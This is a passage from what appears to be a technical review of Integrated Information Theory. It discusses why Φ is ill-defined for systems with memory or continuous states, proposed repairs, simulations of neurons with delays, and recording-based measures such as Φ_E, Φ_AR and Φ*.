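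An experiment does not settle the matter. To obtain the table, Mayner and colleagues prescribe putting the system into each of its states and observing the next one. An experimenter who holds the unit in a state for two steps will get the first row. One who holds it for only one step will get one of the last two, depending on what the unit was doing beforehand. The method specifies no holding time because the length makes no difference for a memoryless system.

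Estimating the distribution from the unit's recorded behaviour wouldn't help either, since Albantakis and colleagues rule out observed frequencies. The choice of distribution can also greatly change the results, even in memoryless systems. Aguilera calculated integrated information for causes twice in his uniform networks of up-or-down units, once with a uniform prior over past states and once with the distribution that the network settles into. With the uniform prior, the highest values came when most units were aligned, far from the critical point. With the settled distribution, the values followed nearly the same curve as those for effects.

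Adding a second unit, B, removes the problem in this example. If A and B copy each other at every step, A repeats its own state from two steps ago because B held that state in between. This is the copying pair, which has a complete table. The lone unit had memory only because the description left B out.

### Barrett and Mediano's three problems

Barrett and Mediano (2019) stated the objection most thoroughly, in *The Φ measure of integrated information is not well-defined*. They set aside how long the calculation takes and whether anyone can test the theory. If consciousness is a fundamental property of physical systems, like mass or charge, and Φ measures it, then Φ must have a value for every physical system, and no other formula should fit the axioms equally well. They argued that version 3.0 failed this standard in three ways.

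One concerns the earth mover's distance, which requires a distance between any two states of the system. In version 3.0, the distance between two states of a system of on–off units was the number of units that differ, but units with more states allow several reasonable choices. Suppose that two neurons fire no spikes in one state, and three and four spikes in another. The distance is 7 if one adds the differences, 5 if one takes the straight-line distance, and 4 if one takes the larger difference. Barrett and Mediano found no principle in the theory for choosing among these, or for choosing the earth mover's distance over other ways of comparing distributions.

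Another difficulty concerns continuous quantities. The voltage across a neuron's membrane has no exact upper or lower limit, and an unlimited range has no uniform distribution. Probabilities must add up to one, but if every millivolt had the same probability, the total would be either zero or infinite. Dividing the voltage into a finite number of bands would avoid this, but someone would then have to choose the bands and show that integrated information doesn't increase without limit as they become narrower.

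The remaining problem is that, for a system with memory, the present state does not fix the distribution over past histories, so the probability of the next state has no definite value, just as with the two-steps-ago unit. Barrett and Mediano's example begins with a memoryless system, a random walk in which a number *S* goes up or down by 1 at each step with equal probability. They then describe it more coarsely, with a unit that is on when *S* is above a threshold θ and off otherwise.

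The coarse unit has memory, because its probability of staying on depends on how long it has been on, not just on its present state. If it has just switched on, *S* must be exactly one above the threshold, so the unit has a probability of 1/2 of staying on. If it then stays on, *S* must have moved up to two above the threshold, and the unit is certain to stay on for the next step. After three steps on, *S* is equally likely to be one or three above the threshold, and the probability of staying on is 3/4.

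A table with one row for "on" needs a single number, and that number depends on where the walk is likely to be:

$$P(\text{on next} \mid \text{on now}) = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(S = \theta + 1 \mid S > \theta)$$

If *S* is equally likely to have any of the first ten values above the threshold, the result is 0.95, and with the first thousand values it is 0.9995. But *S* has no highest value, and a uniform distribution over infinitely many values doesn't exist, so the entry is undefined. The limit as the range grows is 1, which would describe a unit that never switches off, but an unbounded walk of this kind is certain to return to the threshold and cross it repeatedly.

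The example combines the problem of memory with that of unlimited ranges. If walls kept the walk within ten steps of the threshold, a uniform distribution would exist and the entry would be 0.95. This weakens the objection, because the investigator would at least have a number to use. But 0.95 would still depend on a decision about how to average, and it would be wrong for a unit that has just switched on, whose probability of staying on is 1/2.

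### Why one graining is enough

Many systems are memoryless at some grainings and not at others. The random walk is memoryless if one records *S* itself but not if one records only which side of the threshold *S* is on. IIT selects the graining that gives the most integrated information, which requires comparing all of them, whereas a theory that specified the correct graining in advance could ignore the rest.

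Suppose that two grainings of a system have values of 0.3 and 0.8, and that a third has no value because its dynamics have memory. One can't conclude that the maximum is 0.8, because there is no third value to compare with it. Barrett and Mediano therefore conclude that a single graining with memory leaves Φ undefined for the whole system. The boundaries of complexes are also left undefined, since a complex must have a higher φ_s than every overlapping system at every graining.

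The method in *Intrinsic units* could support a reply. Marshall and colleagues start from a complete table for the finest units, work out the probabilities of sequences of fine states, and then map those sequences onto the states of coarser units. They therefore don't treat each coarse graining as a separate system that needs its own memoryless dynamics. If the finest table exists, a table for every permitted coarse graining can be derived from it. This requires weighting the fine states, because many of them correspond to one coarse state, but a uniform weighting is always available for a finite number of on–off units.

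This would answer the claim that one graining with memory invalidates the maximum, provided that the finest level is finite and memoryless. However, the table for a coarse graining would then describe one step from an averaged starting point, as the 0.95 does for the walk between walls, and reusing it for the next step can give wrong predictions. Whether such a table captures the causal power of the coarse units is disputable, and this matters because IIT compares grainings to determine which units an experience depends on.

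### What version 4.0 changed

Version 4.0 dealt with the problem of distances by replacing the earth mover's distance with the intrinsic difference, which doesn't require a distance between states. It left the other two problems in place. When Barrett, Mediano and colleagues restated the case in 2026, they repeated the objections about memory and continuous states but dropped the one about distances.

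They add that researchers often record continuous quantities that also have no strict limits, such as local field potentials, the voltages produced by groups of neurons. They also say that nobody knows whether integrated information stays finite as the number of states per unit increases. Marshall and colleagues' framework would avoid this increase because it allows each unit exactly two states at every graining. More states would imply a mechanism inside the unit for telling them apart, and therefore finer units. But this moves the difficulty to the number of units, which could still grow as the description gets finer.

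On memory, the restatement is if anything broader than the original, because all three main quantities of version 4.0 (φ_s, the cause-effect structure and Φ) depend on the probability of the next state given only the present one. Barrett and colleagues also conclude that nobody can use a realistic model of the whole brain to derive a mathematical link between Φ and the perturbational complexity index, the proxy that uses the brain's response to a magnetic pulse. Such a model would have memory, so its Φ would be undefined.

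### Memory in brains

Barrett and Mediano say that brain dynamics have memory at many levels, and they cite one study from each end of the range. Fuliński and colleagues (1998) found non-Markovian fluctuations in the current through ion channels, the pores that let charged particles cross a cell's membrane. Von Wegner and colleagues (2017) found that sequences of microstates in electroencephalography (EEG) recordings of people at rest were also non-Markovian. Microstates are brief, recurring patterns of voltage on the scalp. Two studies are weak evidence for a claim about many levels, but there are good physical reasons to expect memory at both of the levels they examined.

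One reason a model of neurons can fail to be memoryless is that signals take time to travel. Suppose that a spike takes 10 milliseconds to get from neuron A to neuron B, and that the model has steps of 1 millisecond. Whether B fires next depends on what A did ten steps ago, and the present states of A and B don't include that information. In the brain, the nerve fibre holds it, because the spike is still travelling along the fibre. A modeller could include it by treating pieces of the fibre as further units. Steps of 10 milliseconds would also work for this connection, but other connections have other delays, and no single step length suits them all.

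Coarse measurement is another source of memory. An EEG electrode picks up the combined activity of a very large number of neurons, so many different states of those neurons produce the same voltage. Earlier voltages help narrow down which state the neurons are in, which improves predictions of the next voltage. Similarly, a channel that a researcher records as "closed" may have any of several shapes, some of which open sooner than others. How long the channel has been closed is a clue to its shape, just as the time since the threshold unit switched on is a clue to the position of the walk.

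Leighton and Lynn (2025), in *Decomposing Non-Markovian History Dependence*, propose a way to measure how much of this memory a process has. They ask how much the state *k* steps back reduces uncertainty about the next state for someone who already knows all the states since then. If *H* is the uncertainty in bits, the reduction is

$$I_k = H(x_t \mid x_{t-1}, \dots, x_{t-k+1}) - H(x_t \mid x_{t-1}, \dots, x_{t-k})$$

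Here *x*ₜ is the state to be predicted and *x*ₜ₋₁ the latest known state. In a memoryless process, only *I*₁ can be above zero. At the opposite extreme, Leighton and Lynn describe a unit that is on when exactly one of its two previous states was on, and follows this rule 90 per cent of the time. Its latest state alone gives no information about the next one, so *I*₁ is zero, but the last two states together remove about 0.53 of the 1 bit of uncertainty. A table built from this unit's long-run behaviour, with rows only for its present state, would show a 50 per cent chance of being on next in every row.

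They also warn against the common shortcut of inferring long memory from long-lasting correlations. Some memoryless systems, such as large ones near a critical point, have long-lasting correlations too. Conversely, correlations in a process with very long memory can decay quickly over any period a researcher can record. Slowly decaying correlations in a brain signal are therefore not, by themselves, evidence against the Markov property.

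Leighton and Lynn applied their measure to the behaviour of 45 fruit flies, not to brain recordings. The data covered several days for each fly at intervals of a hundredth of a second, and they classified each moment as "active" or "inactive". At the shortest time steps, the flies' behaviour looked almost memoryless, mainly because a fly rarely switches state within a hundredth of a second, so its latest state nearly always predicts the next one. As Leighton and Lynn lengthened the steps, the latest state gave less information and earlier states gave more. Memory was strongest at a scale of about 7 seconds and then declined. At the longest steps, they could measure its effects up to 16 minutes back.

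This matters for IIT because it shows that the choice of time step can create memory in real data. Finding one time step at which a brain is nearly memoryless doesn't solve the problem, because the theory also requires integrated information to be calculated at every other time step.

### Whether the postulates themselves assume it

It matters whether the assumption is in a postulate or a formula, because replacing a formula would change the theory less. None of the six axioms mentions history. The existence postulate requires only cause–effect power, and the two-steps-ago unit seems to have it. If someone switches the unit on for a single step, it will be on again two steps later, whatever it would have done otherwise. Yet when the past is held independent of the present, as in the last two rows of the unit's table, the formula assigns it no causal power. The verbal postulate and the formula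 disagree in this case, which suggests that only the formula is wrong.

Albantakis and colleagues leave some room for this reading when they say that some choices in the algorithm remain open, although their examples are ties and background conditions, not memory. Barrett and Mediano also criticize Φ "in its current formulation", and much of their discussion is about possible reformulations.

Other passages suggest the opposite. In their methodological guidelines, Albantakis and colleagues say that a transition probability matrix ideally captures all of a system's cause–effect power, and that this assumption is "embedded in IIT's zeroth postulate", which is existence. Marshall and colleagues go further, holding that a physical system at the finest grain is just its transition probability matrix, with no mass, charge or other property underneath. If that is right, an earlier state could act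 only through the present one.

The information postulate supports this stricter reading, because it requires the system to pick out its cause and effect by being in its present state. Suppose two systems had the same units, connections and present state, and differed only in their pasts. If the past alone could make a difference, they might have different cause-effect structures, and therefore different experiences, because of something that no longer exists. That would be hard to reconcile with the claim that an experience exists for itself, here and now.

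The stricter reading fits the proponents' own words better. It also lets them answer the objection on principle, by saying that a system with memory is a memoryless system described incompletely. Physics supports this to some extent. As Leighton and Lynn put it, the fundamental laws are Markovian for closed systems, and memory in biology comes from coarse descriptions. On this view, the two-steps-ago unit could not be a whole physical system, because something has to store the earlier state in the meantime.

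But the answer applies only to a complete description at the finest level, and nobody has one for a brain. A brain isn't a closed system, so the description would also have to include whatever acts on it from outside. The models that neuroscientists use, with delays between neurons or voltages summed over many cells, would have no Φ until someone derived their tables from the finest-level table. The finest level would also have to consist of a finite number of two-state units, but Barrett and colleagues point out that the most successful theories in physics describe continuous fields. Albantakis and colleagues list a possible conflict with current physics among the ways IIT could be wrong. A field whose next state depends only on its present one satisfies the assumption of memoryless dynamics, but it has infinitely many possible states, and the uniform prior is undefined unless those states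 have strict limits.

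## Attempts to extend the calculation to systems with memory

The usual way to handle a system with memory is to include its past in its present state. If the next state depends on the present state and the one before it, an investigator can treat those two as a single larger state. This larger state determines the probabilities of the next larger state, so the system has a complete transition probability matrix and the calculation can go ahead.

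### Adding past states to the present state

Take the unit that repeats its state from two steps ago, and let A stand for its state now and B for its state one step ago:

$$A_t = x_t, \qquad B_t = x_{t-1}$$

One step later, A is the unit's new state, which by the rule equals the old B. B is the state the unit has just left, which is the old A. So

$$A_{t+1} = B_t, \qquad B_{t+1} = A_t$$

These are the rules for two units that copy each other. The two tables are identical, so version 4.0 gives the same φ_s of 2 ibits and Φ of 4 ibits. Without B, the unit had a φ_s of 0 or 1, depending on which of the earlier assumptions about its past one used. The 2025 revision gives zero here, as it does for every deterministic system, but the effect returns with noise. If the unit repeats its earlier state correctly 75 per cent of the time, the enlarged system has a φ_s of about 0.42.

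Longer delays give larger complexes. For example, a unit that repeats its state from three steps ago becomes a one-way ring of three copying units, whose φ_s was again 2 before the revision.

Including more history than necessary does no harm. Suppose someone adds a variable for the previous state to a unit that copies itself. The added variable depends on the unit but has no influence on it, so a one-way cut separates them without loss. The pair has a φ_s of zero, and the unit alone keeps its φ_s of 1.

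Whether the result of 2 means anything depends on what B is. B could be a second neuron, or a loop of nerve fibre that holds a signal for one step and then returns it. Either way, an experimenter could set B without manipulating A, or inject noise into either connection. But B could also be just a column in the investigator's records, and the investigator could still fill in the table by controlling the unit for two steps in a row to produce all four combinations of A and B.

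The difference matters when the investigator makes a cut. If B is only a record, the investigator can still cut its influence on A by replacing the unit's earlier state with a coin toss. But cutting A's influence on B makes no sense, because B's next state is A's present state by definition, and noise there would falsify the record without changing anything the unit does. If only the first cut counts, the loss is 1 bit instead of 2. A record also has no causes or effects of its own, so the existence postulate gives no reason to count it as a unit. The repair therefore always gives a number, but that number measures causal power only if some physical part stores the earlier state.

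Adding units to represent past states also makes the calculation much larger. If the next state depends on the *k* latest states of *n* on–off units, the enlarged system has *n* × *k* units and its table has 2^(*nk*) rows. Ten neurons with delays of up to 10 milliseconds, modelled in steps of 1 millisecond, become 100 units with about 1.3 × 10^30 rows. Even two neurons with five steps of memory become a ten-unit system, with 40 million cuts to compare. Shorter time steps enlarge the system further, because the same delay then covers more steps.

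### Ever longer histories

An investigator may not know how far back a system's memory goes, so Barrett and Mediano considered letting the history grow without limit. The investigator would treat all the past states as independent and equally likely, calculate integrated information with longer and longer histories, and see whether the results approach a fixed value. In a model whose delays have a maximum length, the results stop changing once the history covers the longest delay.

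Barrett and Mediano argue that the limit fails for non-ergodic systems, whose long-run statistics never settle into a single pattern independent of where they started. Their example is the random walk, which is typically about 10 steps from its starting point after 100 steps and about 100 away after 10,000. Its range of possible positions keeps widening as the history gets longer, so there is no final distribution to average over.

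The example is less of a problem than it seems. The walk is always exactly one step above the threshold when the coarse unit switches on, so a record of the unit's own states back to its latest switch contains everything relevant to its next state. Once a history includes a switch, extending it further back does not change the probability of the next state.

Under other rules, the answer never settles as more of the past is included. Suppose a unit's chance of being on next equals the fraction of all its past steps in which it was on, and that, counting back from now, it was on for 1 step, off for 2, on for 4, off for 8, and so on. The chance is 1/3 looking back 15 steps, 0.68 looking back 31, and 1/3 again looking back 63, and it keeps swinging in this way. But this rule is artificial, and for most models of neurons the size of the enlarged table is a more serious obstacle than the lack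 of a limit.

Treating all histories as equally likely causes a different problem, because some histories can't occur. The threshold unit can't produce "off, on, on, off", since two consecutive steps on guarantee a third, yet a uniform prior gives that history the same weight as those that do occur. Weighting all *states* equally is easier to defend, because an experimenter could in principle set the system to any of them. To produce an impossible history, the experimenter would have to override the dynamics whose causal power the calculation is supposed to measure.

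Barrett and Mediano also suggest a different starting point, Kolmogorov–Sinai entropy, which measures how fast a system produces new information at whichever graining gives the highest rate. It has a definite value for every ergodic system, and they hope more general kinds of entropy could extend it to non-ergodic systems. They don't give a formula for integrated information based on it.

### Whole trajectories

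Kleiner and Tull (2020), in *The Mathematical Structure of Integrated Information Theory*, tried to avoid the one-step table. They rewrote version 3.0 as a general procedure that assigns an experience to each state of a physical system. The probabilities of causes and effects are a separate input to this procedure and can be replaced without changing the rest. They replaced them with probabilities based on trajectories, meaning the whole course of a system's states over time.

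Suppose that one wants to know how a mechanism in state *m* constrains a purview at a later time *t*. Set the mechanism to *m* at time 0, let the rest of the system start in each of its *N* possible states *v* in turn, follow each trajectory, and average the results:

$$p_t(w) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{v} P(\text{purview in state } w \text{ at time } t \mid m, v \text{ at time } 0)$$

The time *t* still has to be chosen. When time is discrete, Kleiner and Tull use neighbouring steps, as version 3.0 does. For continuous time, they mention using rates of change or a fixed interval, but prefer the limits as *t* goes to infinity for effects and to minus infinity for causes, "in case they exist".

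The limit is a strange choice for a measure of causal power. A system that oscillates forever has no limit. A noisy system that eventually loses all trace of its starting state has the same limit from every state, so its mechanisms would constrain nothing and it would have no integrated information. For example, a membrane voltage that always decays to its resting value ends up the same whatever happened at time 0. A fixed interval would avoid this, but the choice of interval would need to be justified.

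Memory poses the more serious difficulty. Kleiner and Tull rely on the fact that physicists define states so that the laws of motion determine each state's trajectory. But for the unit that repeats its state from two steps ago, the current state does not determine the trajectory.

Barrett and colleagues made a related objection in 2026. At several points, the calculation must determine how one part of a system would evolve if another part's present state were unknown. Suppose A copies B's state from two steps earlier. Averaging over B's present states does not specify B's previous state, so A's next state is still undetermined, and following A for longer doesn't help.

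Including B's previous state in the system's state from the start would repeat the earlier repair. The proposal therefore does more for continuous time than for memory. Kleiner and Tull wrote that they didn't consider these particular definitions satisfying as a general version of IIT. They also proposed handling states of unlimited range by averaging over a large finite region, but someone would have to choose the region. Integrated information in their framework is still a minimum over partitions.

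Kearney (2026), in *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation*, also works with paths. Caliber, in physics, is the entropy of a system's possible paths, which is high when many paths are about equally likely. The principle of maximum caliber is to choose the distribution over paths with the highest entropy the known constraints allow. Kearney defines information as the amount by which the caliber of a system's actual behaviour falls short of this maximum.

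Suppose that a unit which is off always stays off, while a unit which is on is equally likely to stay on or switch off. Three one-step paths are possible, and the maximum-caliber distribution gives each a probability of 1/3. Knowing that the unit is off leaves one path out of three, which is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits of information. Knowing that it is on leaves two, which is about 0.58 bits. In general, the distribution assigns a starting state *x* the probability

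$$\mu(x) = \frac{e^{h(x)}}{\sum_{x'} e^{h(x')}}$$

where *h*(*x*) is the entropy of the next state given *x*, in natural units. States with more varied futures get more weight. In a deterministic system, *h* is zero everywhere and all the weights are equal, so Kearney recovers the uniform prior over past states that version 3.0 uses.

The switch to paths does not remove the assumption of memoryless dynamics. Kearney defines the basic object of the theory as a Markov process with a transition probability matrix, and builds longer paths by applying the same matrix repeatedly. Adding constraints on how often one state follows another changes the probabilities in the matrix, but the process stays memoryless. Constraints on states two or more steps apart would produce paths with memory, so the principle could probably accommodate memory, but Kearney's derivation concerns consecutive states.

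The search over partitions remains too. If ψ is the information in the intact system and ψ(θ) the information after a cut θ, integration is

$$\varphi = \min_\theta\, \big[\psi - \psi(\theta)\big]$$

This φ differs from φ_s. Kearney defines a cut as holding the input from the other part at its actual state instead of replacing it with noise. The two copying units are therefore as predictable after the cut as before, and their integration is zero. Kearney presents the framework as inspired by IIT, with its exact relation to Φ still unproven.

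### Memory as something present now

A defender of IIT can instead argue that no complete physical system has memory in the relevant sense, because the past affects the future only through traces that exist now, such as a spike still travelling along a nerve fibre. Kearney attributes a similar distinction to recent versions of the theory, in which fundamental causal events are memoryless but their physical manifestations may not be. Kearney doubts that this distinction will persuade sceptics.

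The Hodgkin–Huxley model, a standard set of equations for how neurons fire, shows how adding variables can make a description memoryless. A neuron's next state depends on its voltage and on how many of its ion channels are open or blocked, so the model has three variables for the channels as well as one for the voltage. With all four, it is memoryless. *The integrated information Φ of an integrate and fire network* (Danilczuk, Pokropski and Suffczynski, 2026) gives a count of the variables this approach would need. With one more variable per neuron for its synapses, three neurons need 15. Even if each variable has only two values, that makes 2^15, or 32,768, states, compared with 8 if one records only which neurons are firing. Reducing a continuous variable to two values also discards detail, which could make the next state depend on earlier states again.

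Unlike the simple repair, this defence uses variables that describe physical things one could manipulate, rather than entries in an investigator's records. But proponents would then have to accept that whatever stores the memory is a candidate part of the complex. If a stretch of nerve fibre holds a signal for 10 milliseconds, pieces of the fibre may belong to the substrate of consciousness along with the neurons.

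A system that is memoryless when described at the finest level may not be memoryless when described at coarser levels, and IIT requires comparing descriptions at every level. Barrett and colleagues say that research into how to make this comparison can't begin until there is a way to handle descriptions with memory. The best answer available is Marshall and colleagues' method, which derives the table of transition probabilities for every coarser description from the finest one.

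The copying pair gives a simple test of the general idea. Suppose that A and B are the finest units, and consider three ways of describing them:

| Description | What the derived table shows | φ_s (version 4.0, before the revision) |
|---|---|---|
| A and B, every step | Each copies the other | 2 |
| A only, every step, with B's states weighted equally | A's next state is a coin toss | 0 |
| A only, every second step | A copies itself | 1 |

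The middle description is the unit with memory, whose table was ambiguous on its own. Deriving that table from the finer one removes the ambiguity, so the investigator can conclude that the finest description has the highest value. In this example, at least, a graining with memory doesn't prevent the comparison.

A derived table can still misrepresent the coarse unit. For the threshold unit with walls ten steps away, the table gives a 0.95 chance of staying on for one step. Using the table twice gives a chance of 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.903, of staying on for two steps, but calculating it directly from the walk gives 0.925. The error arises because a unit that has stayed on for one step is no longer equally likely to be at each position.

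A proponent can reply that IIT never uses the table twice. φ_s concerns a single step from the present state, and the table gives the right average for that step. This is a fair answer to the charge that the value is undefined, but it leaves open whether the theory should use an average. Calling 0.95 the unit's own causal power treats several physical situations as equal even though they differ in what happens next.

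### Calculations on neurons with memory

Two groups have calculated Φ for simulated neural systems in which memory matters, using version 3.0 of the theory and transition probabilities estimated from observed activity. Leung and Tsuchiya (2022), in *Emergence of Integrated Information at Macro Timescales in Real Neural Recordings*, began with a simulation of two noisy voltages. Each voltage weakly inhibited itself and, when it was above a threshold, strongly excited the other, both after a delay of 10 time steps. They ran the model ten times for 20,000 steps, classified each voltage as on when it was above its median and off otherwise, and counted how often each joint state led to each state τ steps later. Φ was highest, at about 0.13, when τ was 10, which is the timescale on which the two voltages interact.

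Leung and Tsuchiya then made the delays irregular, so that each influence arrived after 9, 10 or 11 steps, with probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, independently of the others. Φ still peaked at 10 steps, but the peak fell to about 0.025, probably because only about half of the influences now arrived exactly 10 steps later, and a table with a 10-step gap misses the rest. When they instead averaged the voltages over blocks of time before making the table, so that slightly early and late influences mostly fell in the same block, Φ did not drop in this way.

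They conclude that memory does not by itself stop Φ from identifying the right timescale, and their simulation supports this for systems with one dominant delay. But changing some of the delays by one step cut Φ to about a fifth of its value, and whether this happened depended on how the researchers prepared the data. The drop matters for IIT because the theory picks out complexes by comparing Φ values.

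Recordings from 13 fruit flies gave a less clear result. Leung and Tsuchiya analysed pairs of channels, drawn from a set of 15, recorded while the flies were awake and under anaesthesia. Φ was higher in the waking flies, but it had no peak at an intermediate timescale. As the time step grew longer, Φ fell when they compared states a fixed interval apart and rose when they averaged over blocks. The ratio of waking to anaesthetised Φ did peak, at about 5 milliseconds, but only with the fixed-interval method. One explanation they offer is that real brains have memory on many timescales at once. Researchers modelling similar signals from monkeys have used 10 to 20 past values at 5-millisecond intervals, or 50 to 100 milliseconds of history.

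Danilczuk and colleagues simulated three connected integrate-and-fire neurons. A neuron of this kind adds up its inputs, loses some of its voltage at each step, and fires and resets when it reaches a threshold. With a resting voltage of zero, the rule is

$$V(t) = \Big(1 - \frac{\Delta t}{\tau}\Big)V(t-1) + \sum_i w_i\, s_i(t-1)$$

where Δ*t* is the length of a step, *w*ᵢ is the strength of the connection from neuron *i*, and *s*ᵢ is 1 if that neuron has just fired and 0 otherwise. Here τ is the time constant, which sets how slowly the voltage leaks away. When τ is one step, nothing carries over, and the neurons behave as the three logic gates (OR, AND and XOR) of a standard example. Their Φ values matched the published ones, such as 1.92 when only the OR neuron is firing.

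With longer time constants, the neurons have a memory that their on–off states don't show. Suppose τ is two steps, each connection has a strength of 75 millivolts, and the AND neuron fires at 100. If one of its inputs fires while the neuron is at rest, its voltage rises to 75 and it stays silent. If the same input fires again, half of the 75 remains, so the voltage reaches 112.5 and the neuron fires. The neuron was silent before each input and the inputs were identical, but it fired only after the second.

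Danilczuk and colleagues recorded only whether each neuron fired. They varied the time constant from one to eight steps and the connection strengths from 0 to 100 millivolts, and built each table from 200-step runs started in each of the eight firing states. Averaged over states, Φ generally increased with the time constant, especially for strengths between 62.5 and 87.5 millivolts. They interpret this as evidence that networks integrate more information when their individual neurons integrate more.

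Although the network is deterministic, some entries in the tables lay between 0 and 1 for longer time constants, because the same firing pattern led to different next patterns depending on the hidden voltages. Each such entry is an average over the voltages that occurred in the runs, so different starting voltages or run lengths could change both the entry and Φ. Danilczuk and colleagues acknowledge that their on–off states may violate the Markov property. They cite a proof that spike times in some noisy networks of this type follow a Markov process, but that doesn't make the on–off states memoryless.

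Both groups obtained definite values because they used observed activity to supply the distribution over past states, which the theory does not specify. IIT's proponents reject the use of observed frequencies, and Barrett and Mediano add that a system's statistics could change as soon as a recording stops. The apparent growth of Φ with the time constant might therefore reflect greater integration, or it might arise because the table omits more of the network's state when the voltages last longer. Recalculating Φ with the voltages included as units would help distinguish these explanations, but even coarsely dividing each voltage into 100 bands would give the three neurons a million joint states.

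## Measures for recorded brain data

The two groups who calculated Φ for neurons with memory used observed activity to fill in a transition probability matrix, then followed the procedure of version 3.0 of the theory. Other researchers don't use a matrix. They measure how well a system's past state predicts its present state in a recording, and how much worse the prediction gets when they treat the system's parts separately.

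### Replacing the uniform prior

Barrett and Seth (2011), in *Practical Measures of Integrated Information for Time-Series Data*, modified the measure from version 2.0 of IIT so that it can be calculated from recordings. In version 2.0, integrated information depends on how much the present state reveals about a past state, with all past states assumed equally likely beforehand. If a system has memory, this assumption leaves its earlier history unspecified, so they replaced the equal probabilities with how often each state occurs in the system's ordinary activity.

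Let *X*ₜ be the system's state at time *t*, and τ a delay that the researcher chooses. The calculation requires only the joint distribution of *X*ₜ₋τ and *X*ₜ, or how often each pair of states occurs τ steps apart. This distribution exists whether or not the system has memory, and also for continuous quantities without strict limits, such as voltages.

The main requirement is that the system is stationary, meaning its statistics stay the same over time. Brain activity is rarely stationary for long, so researchers remove slow trends or cut recordings into short windows. But a short window may miss states the brain would enter later.

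These measures can give a definite value for a system with memory, but they don't fully describe that memory because they compare the present with a single earlier moment. For example, Leighton and Lynn's unit depends on the combination of its last two states, yet it looks random at a delay of either one or two steps. Researchers can, however, repeat the calculation for several delays. When Barrett and Seth simulated eight units that responded to their three latest states, integrated information was highest at a delay of two steps.

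When a measure uses observed frequencies, its result no longer depends on what the system would do from every state. Suppose the copying pair starts with A on and B off. Left alone, it alternates forever between "A on, B off" and "A off, B on". Two unconnected units that each switch at every step, starting in opposite states, produce the same recording. Version 4.0, before its revision, gives the copying pair a φ_s of 2 and the unconnected pair zero, but no calculation from the recording alone can distinguish the two pairs.

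Noise reduces this problem because it moves a system through more of its states. If each unit in the copying pair makes an error 1 per cent of the time, the pair eventually spends equal time in all four states, and the observed distribution matches the uniform prior. But an error occurs only about once every 50 steps, so a short recording may still contain only the alternation.

Barrett and Seth describe their change as moving from measuring a system's capacity to measuring a process, and they suggest that consciousness itself may be a process, as William James thought. That would change IIT substantially. For example, the theory distinguishes silent neurons from disabled ones, but the two look the same in a recording.

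### Whole-minus-sum information

These measures use mutual information, the average amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. If *H* is uncertainty (entropy) in bits, then

$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y)$$

Whole-minus-sum information is the mutual information between the past and present of the whole system, minus the same quantity for each part. For a partition θ into parts *M*¹, *M*² and so on,

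$$\varphi(\theta) = I(X_{t-\tau};X_t) - \sum_k I(M^k_{t-\tau};M^k_t)$$

Barrett and Seth's Φ_E (the E stands for "empirical") is the value of φ at the minimum partition. To find that partition, they consider only splits into two parts and choose the one with the lowest φ after normalising as in version 2.0.

In a long recording of the noisy copying pair, the past of the whole system gives 1.84 bits of information about its present. Neither unit's past gives any information about its own present, since each unit copies the other, so Φ_E is 1.84. In a short recording that contains only the alternation, the whole system's past gives 1 bit about its present, and each unit's past also gives 1 bit about its own present, so Φ_E is 1 − 2 = −1.

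If the variables are jointly normal, their covariances are enough to calculate Φ_E, because

$$I(X_{t-\tau};X_t) = \frac{1}{2}\log_2 \frac{\det \Sigma(X_t)}{\det \Sigma(X_t \mid X_{t-\tau})}$$

Here Σ is a covariance matrix, and its determinant measures the overall spread of the states. The numerator is the spread before the past state is known, and the denominator is the spread that remains afterwards.

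For variables that are not normal, estimating the full distribution can take more data than anyone has. Barrett and Seth therefore proposed a second measure, Φ_AR (for "auto-regressive"), which uses the errors of a linear prediction. If *E*_X are the errors when the whole system predicts itself across the delay, and *E*_M those when a part predicts itself, then

$$\varphi_{AR}(\theta) = \frac{1}{2}\log_2 \frac{\det \Sigma(X)}{\det \Sigma(E_X)} - \sum_k \frac{1}{2}\log_2 \frac{\det \Sigma(M^k)}{\det \Sigma(E_{M^k})}$$

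Φ_AR equals Φ_E when the variables are normally distributed. In simulations with strongly skewed noise, Φ_AR stayed close to its values for normal noise. This was an easy test because the units still influenced one another linearly, and Φ_AR leaves out any influence that a linear prediction misses.

### How integration can come out negative

Suppose units A and B start in the same state and keep it until an outside signal makes both switch. The signal arrives in 11 per cent of steps. Neither unit affects the other.

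Before anyone looks at the past, there is 1 bit of uncertainty about the pair, which is either all on or all off. Knowing the previous state leaves 0.5 bits, the uncertainty about whether the signal has arrived. The whole system's past therefore gives 0.5 bits about its present. But A's past gives 0.5 bits about A, and B's past gives 0.5 bits about B, so

$$\varphi = 0.5 - (0.5 + 0.5) = -0.5$$

Both parts carry the same half bit, and the formula subtracts it twice, which makes the result negative. A negative amount of integration makes little sense, and zero would be the natural answer.

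Stochastic interaction, one of the two measures that Kitazono and colleagues used to test Queyranne's algorithm, is never negative, but it counts outside influences as internal ones. *Complexity as Causal Information Integration* (Langer and Ay, 2020) describes this as a known criticism of the measure. Stochastic interaction equals whole-minus-sum information plus the mutual information between the parts at a single moment. With a uniform prior over past states, the two measures are the same and equal the average of the version 2.0 measure. With observed frequencies, they can differ. In the example, A and B share 1 bit at any moment, so stochastic interaction is −0.5 + 1 = 0.5, although nothing passes between the units.

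### Decoding with the wrong model

Masafumi Oizumi and colleagues proposed another measure, Φ*, which gives the answer of zero. Imagine someone who tries to work out a system's earlier state from its later one, using a model in which the parts develop independently. If *x* is the earlier state and *x*′ the later one, the model is

$$q(x' \mid x) = \prod_k P(m'^{\,k} \mid m^k)$$

where *m*ᵏ and *m*′ᵏ are the states of part *k*. The most information that this person could obtain with the wrong model is *I*\*, and Φ* is the shortfall:

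$$\Phi^* = I(X_{t-\tau};X_t) - I^*, \qquad I^* = \max_\beta \tilde I(\beta)$$

$$\tilde I(\beta) = -\sum_{x'} P(x')\log_2 \sum_x P(x)\,q(x' \mid x)^\beta + \sum_{x,x'} P(x,x')\log_2 q(x' \mid x)^\beta$$

The number β adjusts how strongly the person relies on the model. In the example, the model treats A and B as two independent pieces of evidence about the past, when they are one piece counted twice. Setting β to 1/2 corrects this exactly, because it takes the square root of the model's probability that neither unit switches. That probability is 0.89 × 0.89, so the square root is 0.89, the true probability. The person then recovers the full 0.5 bits, so Φ* is zero. For a long recording of the noisy copying pair, the wrong model is useless, so *I*\* is zero and Φ* is 1.84.

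Φ* can't be negative or exceed the total mutual information. Computing it requires a search for the best β at every partition. This search is quick for discrete or normal variables, but no formula is known for other continuous variables.

### Separating redundancy from synergy

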